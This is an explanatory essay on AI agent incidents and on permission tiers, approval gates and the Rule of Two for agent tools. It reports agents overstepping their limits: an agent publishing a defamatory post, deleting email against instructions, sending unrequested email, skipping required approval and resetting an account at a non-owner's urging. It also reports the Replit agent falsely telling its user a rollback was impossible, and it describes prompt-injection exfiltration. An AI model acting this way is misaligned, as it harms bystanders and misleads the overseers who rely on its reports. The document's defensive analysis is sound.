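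The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. It then linked to the post in a comment under the closed proposal, saying that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib (Willison's link post of the same title, 2026).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog about its work so that the operator would not have to read its messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", according to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces. The agent was therefore bringing some decisions to the operator, who told it to stop asking. The operator says nobody reviewed the post before it went up.

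The agent had some written rules, in the file that defined its personality. It was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. It was also supposed to have strong opinions and not stand down when it was right. The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared. A post accusing a stranger of prejudice plainly breaks the rule against being an asshole, but a language model instructed not to stand down may not apply the rule that way.

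The technical precautions were better than the written ones. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. These measures protected the operator but not the people the agent might write about.

How much the operator knew remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human did everything while posing as an AI. The best evidence for the first explanation is the agent's activity record on GitHub, where it submitted its code. Shambaugh found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous, has an obvious interest in playing down any involvement, and could have sent the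 agent messages throughout.

Most of the harm fell on Shambaugh, who spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article attributing to him quotations that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew it. The operator made a conditional apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, but had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

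An approval step protects other people only when the owner would refuse the action, so holding each post until the operator had read it might not have stopped the attack. The operator may have wanted the post to appear. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator might have approved the post out of curiosity, since they watched the reaction for six days without switching the agent off. The simplest protection would have been a private blog, because the operator wanted a convenient way to follow the agent's work and a page that nobody else could see would have served just as well.

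### Deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email account. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes her instruction to the agent: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

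The cause was the way agents handle long conversations. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and this limit is called its context window. As a conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's inbox contained enough text to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the model was left with only the request to tidy the inbox.

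Before OpenClaw compresses a conversation, it prompts the agent to save important information to a file (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). This makes the agent less likely to lose an instruction, but doesn't rule it out, because the model decides what counts as important.

Yue was watching and used her phone to send the agent several commands to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down. Her commands were messages to the same model that had lost her first instruction. Ending the program worked because it did not depend on the model following an instruction.

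ComplexDiscovery reports that the agent deleted over 200 messages, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Any loss fell on Yue and perhaps on people waiting for a reply. Many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks, so a mistake like this would be mostly a nuisance, provided the agent can't empty the bin.

Several controls would have prevented the deletions. The agent's task was to make suggestions, so it needed permission to read the inbox but not to delete from it. If Yue had wanted it to carry out the deletions later, the harness could have held every call to the delete tool until she approved it. A rule in the harness doesn't pass through the context window, so compaction can't remove it.

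She had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it behaved well, and she later called her confidence a rookie mistake. The real inbox was larger, and its volume triggered the compaction. Even if a trial on a small sample shows that an agent understands a task, it can't reveal a fault that appears only above a certain size.

### An email nobody asked for

Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the AI assistant Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The AI Incident Database's page on Stanton dates this to 21 August 2026, a little before Instinct bought Annica Benning a bikini with store credit. Instinct's maker, Spear Street Technology, connects it to a user's email, messages, calendar, audio, location and screen data, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*.

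*Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database notes that the email was innocuous, and Stanton reported no damage from it. But she lost trust in the assistant and disconnected it from her email. This was reasonable, since the same check would have been missing for an email that mattered. The company said it was taking early users' concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

An approval link for every outgoing email, like the one Benning described for credit card purchases, would have stopped this email. Letting the assistant write drafts that only Stanton could send would also have stopped it. This would take her a few seconds per message, and the assistant would still do most of the work.

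Disconnecting an account from an agent limits only the agent's later access to it. Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, cut off Instinct's access to her Google account, and three hours later it summarised her emails. An automatically written entry by the OECD's incident monitor, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, says the assistant kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its permission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* explains more carefully that Instinct had kept copies of her emails for searching, and that the last stored message dated from before she disconnected it. The connection was therefore probably off, but an owner who wants the data gone must also ask for the copies to be deleted.

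### Tests with a known number of runs

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs in an August 2026 report. Because the institute also counted the runs that went well, the report shows how often such actions happened, while individual cases show only that they can happen.

That is about 8% of the runs. The estimate is rough because there were so few runs. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. Affected runs averaged nearly two actions each, so the 19 actions across 122 runs amount to about 16 per 100 runs, almost double the share of runs in which anything went wrong. An owner can use the 8% figure to estimate how often a run will need attention, but needs both figures to estimate how much there will be to clear up.

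The figure applies to the institute's own runs, and an office assistant has different tasks, different tools and often a different model. An unsanctioned action can also be harmless, as Stanton's email was.

In February 2026, for the study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases, including some in which agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who were not their owners, or made destructive changes to their own systems.

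In one of them, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret. After the agent revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when the agent asked a second time. It then reset the account and lost access to its email, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone.

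Two precautions failed in that exchange. The agent lacked a delete tool, but its unrestricted access to the computer's command line let it do something more drastic than delete one message. It also asked for approval twice, but from the person making the request rather than from its owner. An approval gate in the harness would have sent the question to the owner, who might have chosen to keep the email account.

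The study's conditions were harsher than those in most homes or offices. OpenClaw's security advice is not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, but the study did so deliberately and placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, not to estimate how often agents fail. Nobody counted the attempts, so the eleven cases from twenty researchers can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

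However, the study also found that the agents rarely used the means they had for working unprompted and often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Failures in routine work could have mundane causes. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly until its owner restricted it to unread ones. Such a fault involves no spending but is embarrassing in front of a client.

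Company surveys also give rates, but as a share of companies rather than of agent actions. ComplexDiscovery cites a 2026 survey by the security firm Saviynt in which 47% of 235 chief information security officers had seen agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways. That 47% would include both a company whose agents misbehaved once in a million tool calls and one whose agents misbehaved every day. Another security firm, HiddenLayer, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and nearly a third did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous year. Both firms sell protection against such problems, so they have some interest in reporting high numbers.

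### How cases come to light

The six cases became known because they were striking or happened to someone with an audience, so they are not a representative sample of what agents do. Yue's post drew nearly nine million views, no doubt partly because of her job title. An accountant who lost 200 emails in the same way might have told only a colleague and restored them from the bin.

Selective reporting also hides some serious harm. If Mac's agent had sent his balances to a stranger who said nothing, he might never have found out. People don't report a false statement they believe or a missing file they never look for. Press coverage therefore probably makes these failures seem more dramatic than they usually are, and may undercount them.

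Much of the evidence also comes from people with an interest in how the incidents are reported. Andon Labs runs its café to show how agents fail, and its agent's odd purchases bring it publicity. Meta has said little beyond confirming the incident and its severity. Rathbun's operator is anonymous, and no full log exists to check the operator's statement against. These sources are enough to establish which tool an agent used and roughly what followed, but they are weaker on motives and causes because those explanations often come from the agent or the person who set it up.

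Sources differ on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database lists Stanton's email as an incident. The OECD's monitor classed the reports about Instinct as a hazard, meaning a risk of future harm, because nobody had documented actual harm. Anyone counting incidents over time therefore has to use one source and its definition throughout.

A handful of stories is even harder to interpret because Muse has 10 million users. Ten reports of serious mishaps could cover every case, a rate of one in a million users, or only ten of 10,000 cases, a rate of one in a thousand.

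## Sorting tools by the harm they can do

A spending limit considers only how much money a tool call spends. In the cases above, the harm depended on other facts, such as who read a message or whether anyone could restore a deleted file. An owner can find out these facts for each tool before the first run. Tools that are similar in these respects can then share a rule, and a tool class is a group of tool calls that share a rule.

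### Five questions

For each tool, the owner asks:

1. Who outside the run will see the effect?
2. Can anyone undo it, and if so, who?
3. In whose name does the agent act?
4. Does the action commit the owner to anything?
5. What does it cost?

Whether other people will see an action matters even when the action is easy to reverse. The program summon-claude, which lets a programmer supervise the coding agent Claude from Slack, always holds certain GitHub actions for approval, and its *Agent Permissions* gives a reason for each. Closing an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of faults and tasks, needs approval because it is "visible to others", although reopening it takes one click.

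The answer to the second question should include who can undo the action. An owner can take an email out of the bin alone, but Annica Benning got out of her no-show fee only because the restaurant agreed. The agent is a poor source for this answer. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then told its user that a rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, according to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions. An agent can also wrongly say that an action is reversible, so an owner should try restoring a deleted item before relying on the bin. Even a working undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

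A message from an account marked as an assistant carries less authority than the same words under a person's name, which is why the Stockholm café's agent used its colleagues' names. If a tool can write under several names, the owner should answer the third question for the name that could do the most harm.

A payment that every spending rule allows can still create a commitment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may allow both the seller and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The fifth question, about cost, should cover store credit and loyalty points as well as cash.

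The most serious answer should decide a tool's class, because an average can hide it. Suppose an owner scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 2 (serious). Permanently deleting the only copy of a contract scores 2 on reversibility and 0 on everything else, an average of 0.4. Posting the lunch menu in the team chat under the owner's name might score 1 on each of the first three questions and 0 on the others, an average of 0.6. Averaging would therefore put posting the menu under closer supervision than deleting the contract, while using the highest score would reverse that order.

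### The small firm's assistant in classes

The table sorts the eight tools of the small firm's assistant. Deleting mail and paying by card each have two rows because the answers for them depend on what the agent deletes or buys.

| Tool call | Who sees it | Who can undo it | In whose name | Commitment | Cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail, read the bank balance | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Nobody's | None | None | Read |
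| Search the web | The search company | Nobody | Nobody's | None | None | Read |
| Write a draft | The owner | The owner | Nobody's until sent | None until sent | None | Private change |
| Move mail to the bin | The owner | The owner, for some weeks | Nobody's | None | None | Private change |
| Post in the team chat | Colleagues | The owner, in part | The assistant's | Rarely any | None | Internal message |
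| Send email | Anyone | Nobody | The firm's | Possible | None | External or permanent |
| Delete mail for good | Nobody at first | Nobody | Nobody's | None | None | External or permanent |
| Buy returnable goods for up to $200 | The seller | The owner, if the seller accepts the return | The firm's | The price | Up to $200 | Small purchase |
| Make any other payment | The seller | Depends on the terms | The firm's | The price and perhaps more | Any | External or permanent |

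A simple set of rules would let an agent read data and make private changes freely, but require it to notify the owner of internal messages. The agent would need approval before doing anything external or permanent, and the spending limits of $200 and $500 would apply to small purchases.

Drafting an email and sending it belong in different classes, even if the words are identical, because the owner can still correct a draft and no client has read it. This doesn't apply to a draft in a shared mailbox, which other people can read, or to a scheduled message, which will be sent unless someone cancels it. The owner should also check that permission to write drafts doesn't include permission to send them.

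Chat posts are harder to classify. Colleagues are a small and usually forgiving audience, and requiring approval for every routine update, such as a toner delivery, would waste the owner's time. But deleting a post doesn't make the people who read it forget it, as Shane Mac found. An agent can therefore post routine updates without approval in a channel that only staff can read. If the channel includes clients as guests, the post should be treated like email. A post based on the bank balance or on somebody's mail should also wait for approval.

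If the owner applied the worst-answer rule literally, a returnable purchase would be external, because the seller sees it and the firm owes the price. It can have its own class because the likely loss is little more than the price, and the spending limit already caps that. This exception suits toner and paper, but not a nonrefundable ticket, an auto-renewing subscription or goods made to order, even at $30. The harness should therefore allow it only at sellers whose terms the owner has checked.

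### Published schemes

The UT Austin lecture, one of several published schemes, sorts agent actions into five tiers by their impact, not by how hard they are to program. Each tier has a default control. Agents may observe, for example by reading logs, and make reversible changes to local files automatically. Reversible changes to something shared, such as a draft pull request (a proposed change to a team's code), trigger a notice. An external action with real consequences, such as sending an email or changing a student's grade, requires a person to approve that exact action. Irreversible or destructive actions, such as deleting data, require two people or a special emergency procedure. The pull request example is also a reason to be cautious about the word "draft", since other people can see a draft pull request.

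*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse. The first four are reading, analysing, drafting for a person and recommending. The next three are internal notes, internal decisions such as closing a case, and external communication, which the paper grades as "hard to reverse". The last five are limited transactions such as blocking a card, moving funds, regulatory filings, changes to access or infrastructure, and creating or empowering other agents. Each deployment has a list of permitted classes and a list of prohibited ones.

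*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes four tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The tiers depend on both what the agent does and whether it works in development, in staging (where final tests are run) or in production, which customers use. Observing and proposing are automatic in all three environments. A direct change is automatic in development, triggers a notice in staging and needs approval in production. Deletion needs approval in development and staging and is forbidden in production. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

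Separate environments for practice and real work would have helped in the Replit case, where one credential gave access to both the development and the production database. Offices have fewer such environments. A firm can give its assistant a test inbox, as Summer Yue did, but an email to a real client has no staging version. The nearest equivalent is to send the email to the owner first.

The table applies the three schemes to the firm's tools. Where a scheme gives no matching example, the placement is by analogy.

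| Tool call | UT Austin | Hsu and colleagues | Narasimha, in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Observe: automatic | Read: no reversal needed | Observe: automatic |
| Write a draft | Local reversible: automatic | Draft for a person: fully reversible | Propose: automatic |
| Post in the team chat | Shared reversible or external | Internal note or external communication | Act: approval |
| Send email | External: exact approval | External communication: hard to reverse | Act: approval |
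| Delete mail for good | Irreversible: two people | No clear class | Destructive: denied |
| Pay by card | External: exact approval | Move funds: irreversible | Act: approval |

The schemes agree on reading, drafting and sending. The chat post is the least certain case, because a message to colleagues is neither private nor external. The longest list has no obvious place for deleting data, which none of its twelve classes or their examples mentions, while both shorter schemes treat deletion as the most serious kind of action. Even a long list can have gaps if it is based on the work of one industry.

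The financial scheme covers something the five questions miss. An agent that raises its own card limit or gives another agent its password does nothing that outsiders see, and the owner can reverse the change at no cost. All five answers make the action look harmless, but it changes what every later action can do. Hsu and colleagues grade changes to access as "risk-amplifying". An owner should put any tool that alters the agent's own permissions, limits or tools in the strictest class, whatever the five answers are.

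Finer classes let an owner set different rules for different actions. With one class for all payments, blocking a stolen card needs the same approval as wiring money abroad. But each class adds a boundary to argue over and an entry to keep up to date. Huang and Zhou (2026) sort actions by reversibility and impact in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. They describe the same trade-off, in which overly coarse classes block safe actions and overly fine ones become a burden to maintain.

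In practice, the number of rules limits how finely tools can be sorted. If the harness can only run, hold or refuse a call, twelve classes still lead to one of three outcomes. Additional classes then help with records and audits. Hsu and colleagues want them for this purpose, so that two banks can describe similar agents in the same words, but a small firm gets little from that. Five yes-or-no questions already allow 32 combinations of answers, and an owner who wrote a rule for each would probably stop maintaining them within a month.

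### Labels that come with the tool

Sorting tools by hand takes time, and many tools come with labels that seem to make it unnecessary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the harness acts as its client. The server can attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. An MCP post from March 2026 explains the annotations and the values a client should assume when they are missing.

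| Annotation | What it tells the client | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes destroy something, as opposed to adding something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether the client can safely repeat the same call | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside parties | Yes |

The defaults are sensibly set for the worst case, but many servers leave the annotations out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

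A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it read-only when it deletes the user's files. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 tells clients to treat annotations as "untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, goes further, saying clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

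The people who designed the annotations also had doubts about them. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display name. The final specification called all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

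An accurate label can be misleading too. Sending an email only adds a message, and the March post advises server authors to mark additive operations as not destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore send the firm's email without asking. The open-world hint should show that the tool reaches outsiders, but the post mainly suggests using it as a cue to examine what the tool returns. None of the four hints covers whose name the agent uses, what it commits the owner to or what the call costs.

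The annotations are still useful as warnings. An owner can believe any server that labels its tool destructive, because a false warning only adds an unnecessary prompt. A read-only label removes a prompt, so the owner should rely on it only with reason to trust the server, for example because the firm runs it. The March post listed five open proposals for new or related labels, including some for marking sensitive data. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations has since counted six.

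### Tools that span every class

A shell runs any command the agent types. It can list files, send an email or erase a disk, so none of the five questions has a single answer for a shell. A browser is just as broad, since a click can open a page or submit an order. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent without a tool for deleting email used the shell to reset its whole mail account.

The harm a tool can do may depend on its arguments, the details that the agent supplies with each call. Narasimha's example is a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Setting the number to three is routine, but setting it to zero switches the program off. The proposed gateway therefore checks both the tool's name and its arguments against written rules. It allows reads within the agent's own area, holds disruptive changes in production for approval, and always blocks commands that set the number of copies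 to zero.

The rules in summon-claude are stricter for shell commands. The user can approve a command for the rest of the session, but the approval covers only that exact text, so a command that differs by one character needs another decision. This is safe but rather tedious, and it works best for an agent that repeats a few commands, such as one that runs the same tests after every change.

The small firm can apply the same idea to email. It could treat messages to colleagues' addresses as internal and still treat all others as external. The harness can compare addresses reliably, but it can interpret the body of a message much less reliably, and a promise to pay $31,000 would be in the body. Checks on arguments therefore work for recipients, amounts and file names, but not for meaning.

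If a tool's arguments are too varied to check, the owner can replace it with narrower tools. For example, an assistant that only needs to look up delivery times can have a tool for that instead of a browser. If the assistant does need a browser, the owner should either put the browser in the strictest class that applies to anything it can do, or run it without saved logins.

A tool's name can be as misleading as its label. The Jira project-tracking service has a tool called fetchAtlassian, which sounds like another tool for reading data. The program summon-claude always blocks it. According to the program's documentation, fetchAtlassian can reach arbitrary resources across projects and products, which bypasses rules written for individual tools.

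### Harmless tools in combination

Mac's bank balances leaked through two tools that were each harmless on their own. OpenAI recommends reviewing each capability alone and in combination. The firm has eight tools, which would mean reviewing 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, too many to think through one by one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shortcut. It concerns prompt injection, the attack in which a stranger's text takes over the agent, and it considers three properties of a session:

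- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as human approval, and not autonomously. The rule builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. It extends his concern with data theft to include damage such as deletion.

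Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with hidden instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant reads the spam, has access to the inbox and can send email, so all three properties are present and the attack can succeed. Removing any one of them prevents the attack.

An owner can apply the rule by marking each tool once and then combining the marks of all the tools in a session.

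| Tool | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive system or private data | Changes things or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the bank balance | No | Yes | No |
| Search the web | Yes | No | If it can open any address |
| Write drafts | No | No | No |
| Send email, post in the team chat, delete mail | No | No | Yes |
| Pay by card | No | Yes | Yes |

Two tools are enough to give the firm's assistant all three properties. Reading mail gives it private data and, because anyone can write to the firm, text from strangers. Sending email adds the third property. The assistant would still have all three without access to the bank balance or the card.

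Web search needs a conditional entry because opening a web address can send information out. If an agent opens an address that contains the user's bank balance, whoever runs the site receives the balance. Meta's example travel assistant may therefore open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. By contrast, summon-claude approves web fetches automatically because they can't modify the user's system, although they can still expose the user's data.

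The firm could limit the assistant to mail from known senders, but it would then miss new customers. It would be better to let the assistant read all mail and write drafts, and have a person send anything that goes to an outsider. Purchases could run in a separate session that works from a list the owner has typed and has no access to the inbox. This separation fails if the mail session writes the shopping list, because a stranger's email could then influence what is bought. Narasimha warns of the same risk with an agent's long-term memory.

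Splitting work among several agents does not by itself limit the harm they can do. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Although no single agent can carry out all three steps, the system can, so they classify the system by what its agents can do together.

The Rule of Two covers attacks, and Meta says that satisfying it is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only its owner's bank accounts and posts in Slack has two of the three properties, so it satisfies the rule, but it could still repeat Mac's mishap without any attacker. To guard against such mistakes, the owner needs a stricter test that checks whether any session can both read something private and pass it on to someone who shouldn't have it.

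### New and changed tools

The LangChain forum's complaint about new tools that nobody adds to the list also applies to classes. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the available tools can change without the owner doing anything. Under its July 2026 revision, a server can offer different tools over time and should notify clients that have asked to hear about changes. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action after an update, and recommends blocking such additions until the person responsible has reviewed them.

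The most important rule is the one for unlisted tools. Under the forum's prefix system, a tool without the prefix runs freely. Under summon-claude's GitHub rules, by contrast, tools whose names begin with "get", "list" or "search" run automatically unless they are on the list of tools that always need approval. Any other unlisted tool waits for a person, so a forgotten entry leads to an unnecessary prompt. For Jira, the program is stricter and refuses unlisted tools outright. Both the GitHub and Jira rules fail closed, meaning the harness refuses or holds an action when the approval it needs is missing. However, a harmful new tool with one of the GitHub prefixes could still run without approval, so a complete list of approved tools is safer than a list of prefixes.

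A familiar tool can also change. Narasimha proposes storing a hash of each tool's description when the owner approves it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the code. If the codes stop matching, the gateway rejects or isolates the server. This catches a server that rewrites its descriptions to slip instructions to the model, but not one that changes what the tool does while keeping the same description, so the tool's permissions still need limits.

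### A gate for one kind of effect

Even a well-sorted list of tools helps only if the approval gate uses it. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent looks after cloud systems and can respond to faults. In its Review setting, the default for new agents, the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the setting covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query external data sources without that approval.

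In Microsoft's example, the agent asks for approval before it restarts a slow application, which may cause 30 to 60 seconds of disruption. If the same agent decided to email every customer about the problem, Review mode would not hold the message, even though nobody could recall it once it was sent. Review mode does what its designers intended, which is to protect infrastructure. Like a spending limit, it reliably controls one kind of effect, but people can easily assume from its name or from habit that it covers more.

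Sample code in the documentation for Agno, a framework for building agents, makes a refund wait for a designated approver but lets an export of customer data run with only a log entry. Agno presents the export as a case where policy calls for tracking but not approval, which might be justified if the data goes to a secure internal folder. If the data could leave the company, the export would need more caution than the refund, because the company could recover some refunds but couldn't undo the disclosure of its customer list.

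Microsoft provides the missing controls separately, as allow, ask or deny rules that an owner can set for each tool. A matching rule overrides the run mode. Under the firm's classes, the owner would set reads and private changes to allow, and email and permanent deletion to ask. The owner can test the setup harmlessly by asking the agent to email another address they own. If the message arrives without a request for approval, the gate does not cover email.

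## Asking for approval when someone is present

Under the small firm's rules, the assistant must get approval before sending any email but can buy returnable goods for up to $200 without asking. In an attended run, the owner can answer a question within seconds, but each question interrupts them. A question is therefore worth asking only if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the interruption.

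### Which calls are worth a question

Whether to ask about a tool call depends on four quantities.

- q is the chance that the call is a regrettable action, meaning one the owner would have refused had they seen it beforehand.
- L is the loss if a regrettable call goes ahead, including harm to other people.
- d is the chance that the person reviewing the call catches the mistake.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the reviewer's time and any delay.

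If the call runs without a question, the average loss is q·L. If the harness asks, the owner pays c every time and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses the mistake, so the average total is c + q·L·(1 − d). Asking is cheaper when:

q·L·d > c

Suppose the assistant is about to email a price quote to a client. There is a 1% chance that the quote is wrong, a wrong quote would cost the firm $2,000, and the owner would catch the error 70% of the time if asked. Asking the owner first is worth 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.7, or $14. For a returnable $20 purchase, a mistake is twice as likely but costs only $4 in postage, so asking is worth 0.02 × 4 × 0.7, or about $0.06. If asking costs $0.50, which is 36 seconds of the owner's time at $50 an hour, the assistant should ask about the email and make the purchase without asking. If only payments required approval, it would ask about the purchase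 and send the email unchecked.

The figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were well off. The answer would change only if the owner had overestimated the value of the email question by a factor of 28, or underestimated that of the purchase question by a factor of nine. Because the rule uses averages, an owner should also have the agent ask about any call that could cause a loss the firm couldn't absorb, however unlikely.

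An owner can make these estimates once for each tool class instead of for each call. Huang and Zhou suggest that the harness apply the resulting rules in order, first blocking actions listed as forbidden, then running those listed as permitted, and asking a person about everything else.

Muse requires users to approve every purchase but is less strict about actions that don't spend money. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), it checks before actions such as sending an email, though users can let it carry out tasks other than purchases without asking and choose how long that permission lasts.

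Asking for approval of every purchase is defensible when the average purchase is over $200. If there is a 2% chance of a mistake that loses $40, each prompt is worth $0.56, slightly more than it costs. But a user who keeps the purchase prompts and turns off the email prompts may well be turning off the more valuable ones.

### Who raises the question

Developers can train a model to ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that could browse websites, run code and use a person's connected accounts. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before finalising actions such as a purchase or an email, then measured how often it did so.

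| Kind of action | How often the agent asked first |
|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% |
| Sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |
| Editing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors. An earlier agent, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1% with two different models, so the overall rate had barely changed. The card gives no sample sizes. A score of 99.9% implies at least several hundred cases, but 100.0% could come from far fewer. The card also doesn't give the number of unnecessary questions, which matters because an agent that asked about everything would score 100% throughout.

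The high score for important messages is encouraging, but it depends on someone recognising that a message is important. Shane Mac's agent probably would not have treated a routine Slack post as high-stakes.

The test also concerned the agent's own mistakes, but a model taken over by a malicious web page may not request approval at all. In a separate OpenAI test, the model without the product's other defences resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out.

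In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks a support agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. The model Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download and run, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and refunded money as well. These figures date from July 2025, and newer models vary. Twenty attempts at one task are too few to judge the model in general, but they show that a written policy can fail to stop an agent most of the time.

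A reviewer can catch a mistake only if the model asks for approval. If the model asks about a share r of the calls it should ask about, and the reviewer catches a share d of the mistakes in those calls, the chance of stopping a mistake is r·d. With d at 0.7, raising r from 91% to 99.9% raises that chance from 64% to 70%. With Qwen's r of 25%, it would be about 18%. When a model nearly always asks, most of the mistakes that get through are therefore ones the reviewer was shown and missed.

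Code outside the model can stop a tool call whether or not the model asks for approval. It also can't lose an instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's agent did. Meta's launch statement (2026) says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a separate system called Sentinel approves it. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is isolated from it. SiliconANGLE says it compares whatever leaves the machine with policies that already authorise such actions. It can then allow the action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios, and a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time.

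In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Tarek Sheasha (2026) writes that the company assumes the agent may be under attack. Meta therefore keeps the agent, its files and its tools in a container, and administrator rights inside the container don't extend outside it. The agent also can't override Sentinel or see real passwords. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which gives outsiders a reason to test these claims. Sheasha still expects Muse to make mistakes.

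Even if the agent can't bypass Sentinel, Sentinel can misjudge an action. By default, Muse asks about only some actions and, according to Meta, acts alone in low-risk cases. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* points out that users must trust Meta's AI to recognise what is low-risk, and suggests they may prefer the "always ask" setting.

The agent must also be unable to bypass this kind of gate. Narasimha argues that the model "is not a security boundary" and that every action should pass through a channel that checks it. In the proposed design for Kubernetes, separate tool servers hold the passwords, and the agent has no direct access to the system it manages. The small firm should likewise keep its mail password in the harness, because an assistant with both the password and a shell can send mail without calling the mail tool.

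Training the model to ask is still useful alongside such a gate, which can only hold an email after it is written. The model can ask which of two conflicting instructions to follow before it writes anything.

### What the approver needs to see

A person can't catch a mistake that the approval screen leaves out. For an email, the screen should contain at least the following.

| Part of the email | What to show | Mistake it can reveal |
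|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every full address, including blind copies, and the members of any group | The agent chose the wrong person with the same first name |
| Sender | The account and the displayed name | The agent is writing as an employee |
| Text | The whole message, including earlier messages quoted below it | The agent promises to pay, or forwards an internal remark |
| Attachments | The files themselves, ready to open | The agent attached another client's contract |
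| Time | When the message will go out | The agent scheduled a reminder for midnight |

Designers often prefer a shorter approval prompt. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language preview that states the main actions and outcomes. For example, the screen would offer to cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco instead of showing the raw command with a booking number. This works well for a cancellation because the flight number and destination are nearly everything the user needs to check.

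When an agent asks for approval to send an email, a short summary can appear above the full text but can't replace it, because the wording itself can cause harm. A summary such as "Confirm the speaking slot" could have described the Davos agent's message accurately while leaving out the 24,000 francs.

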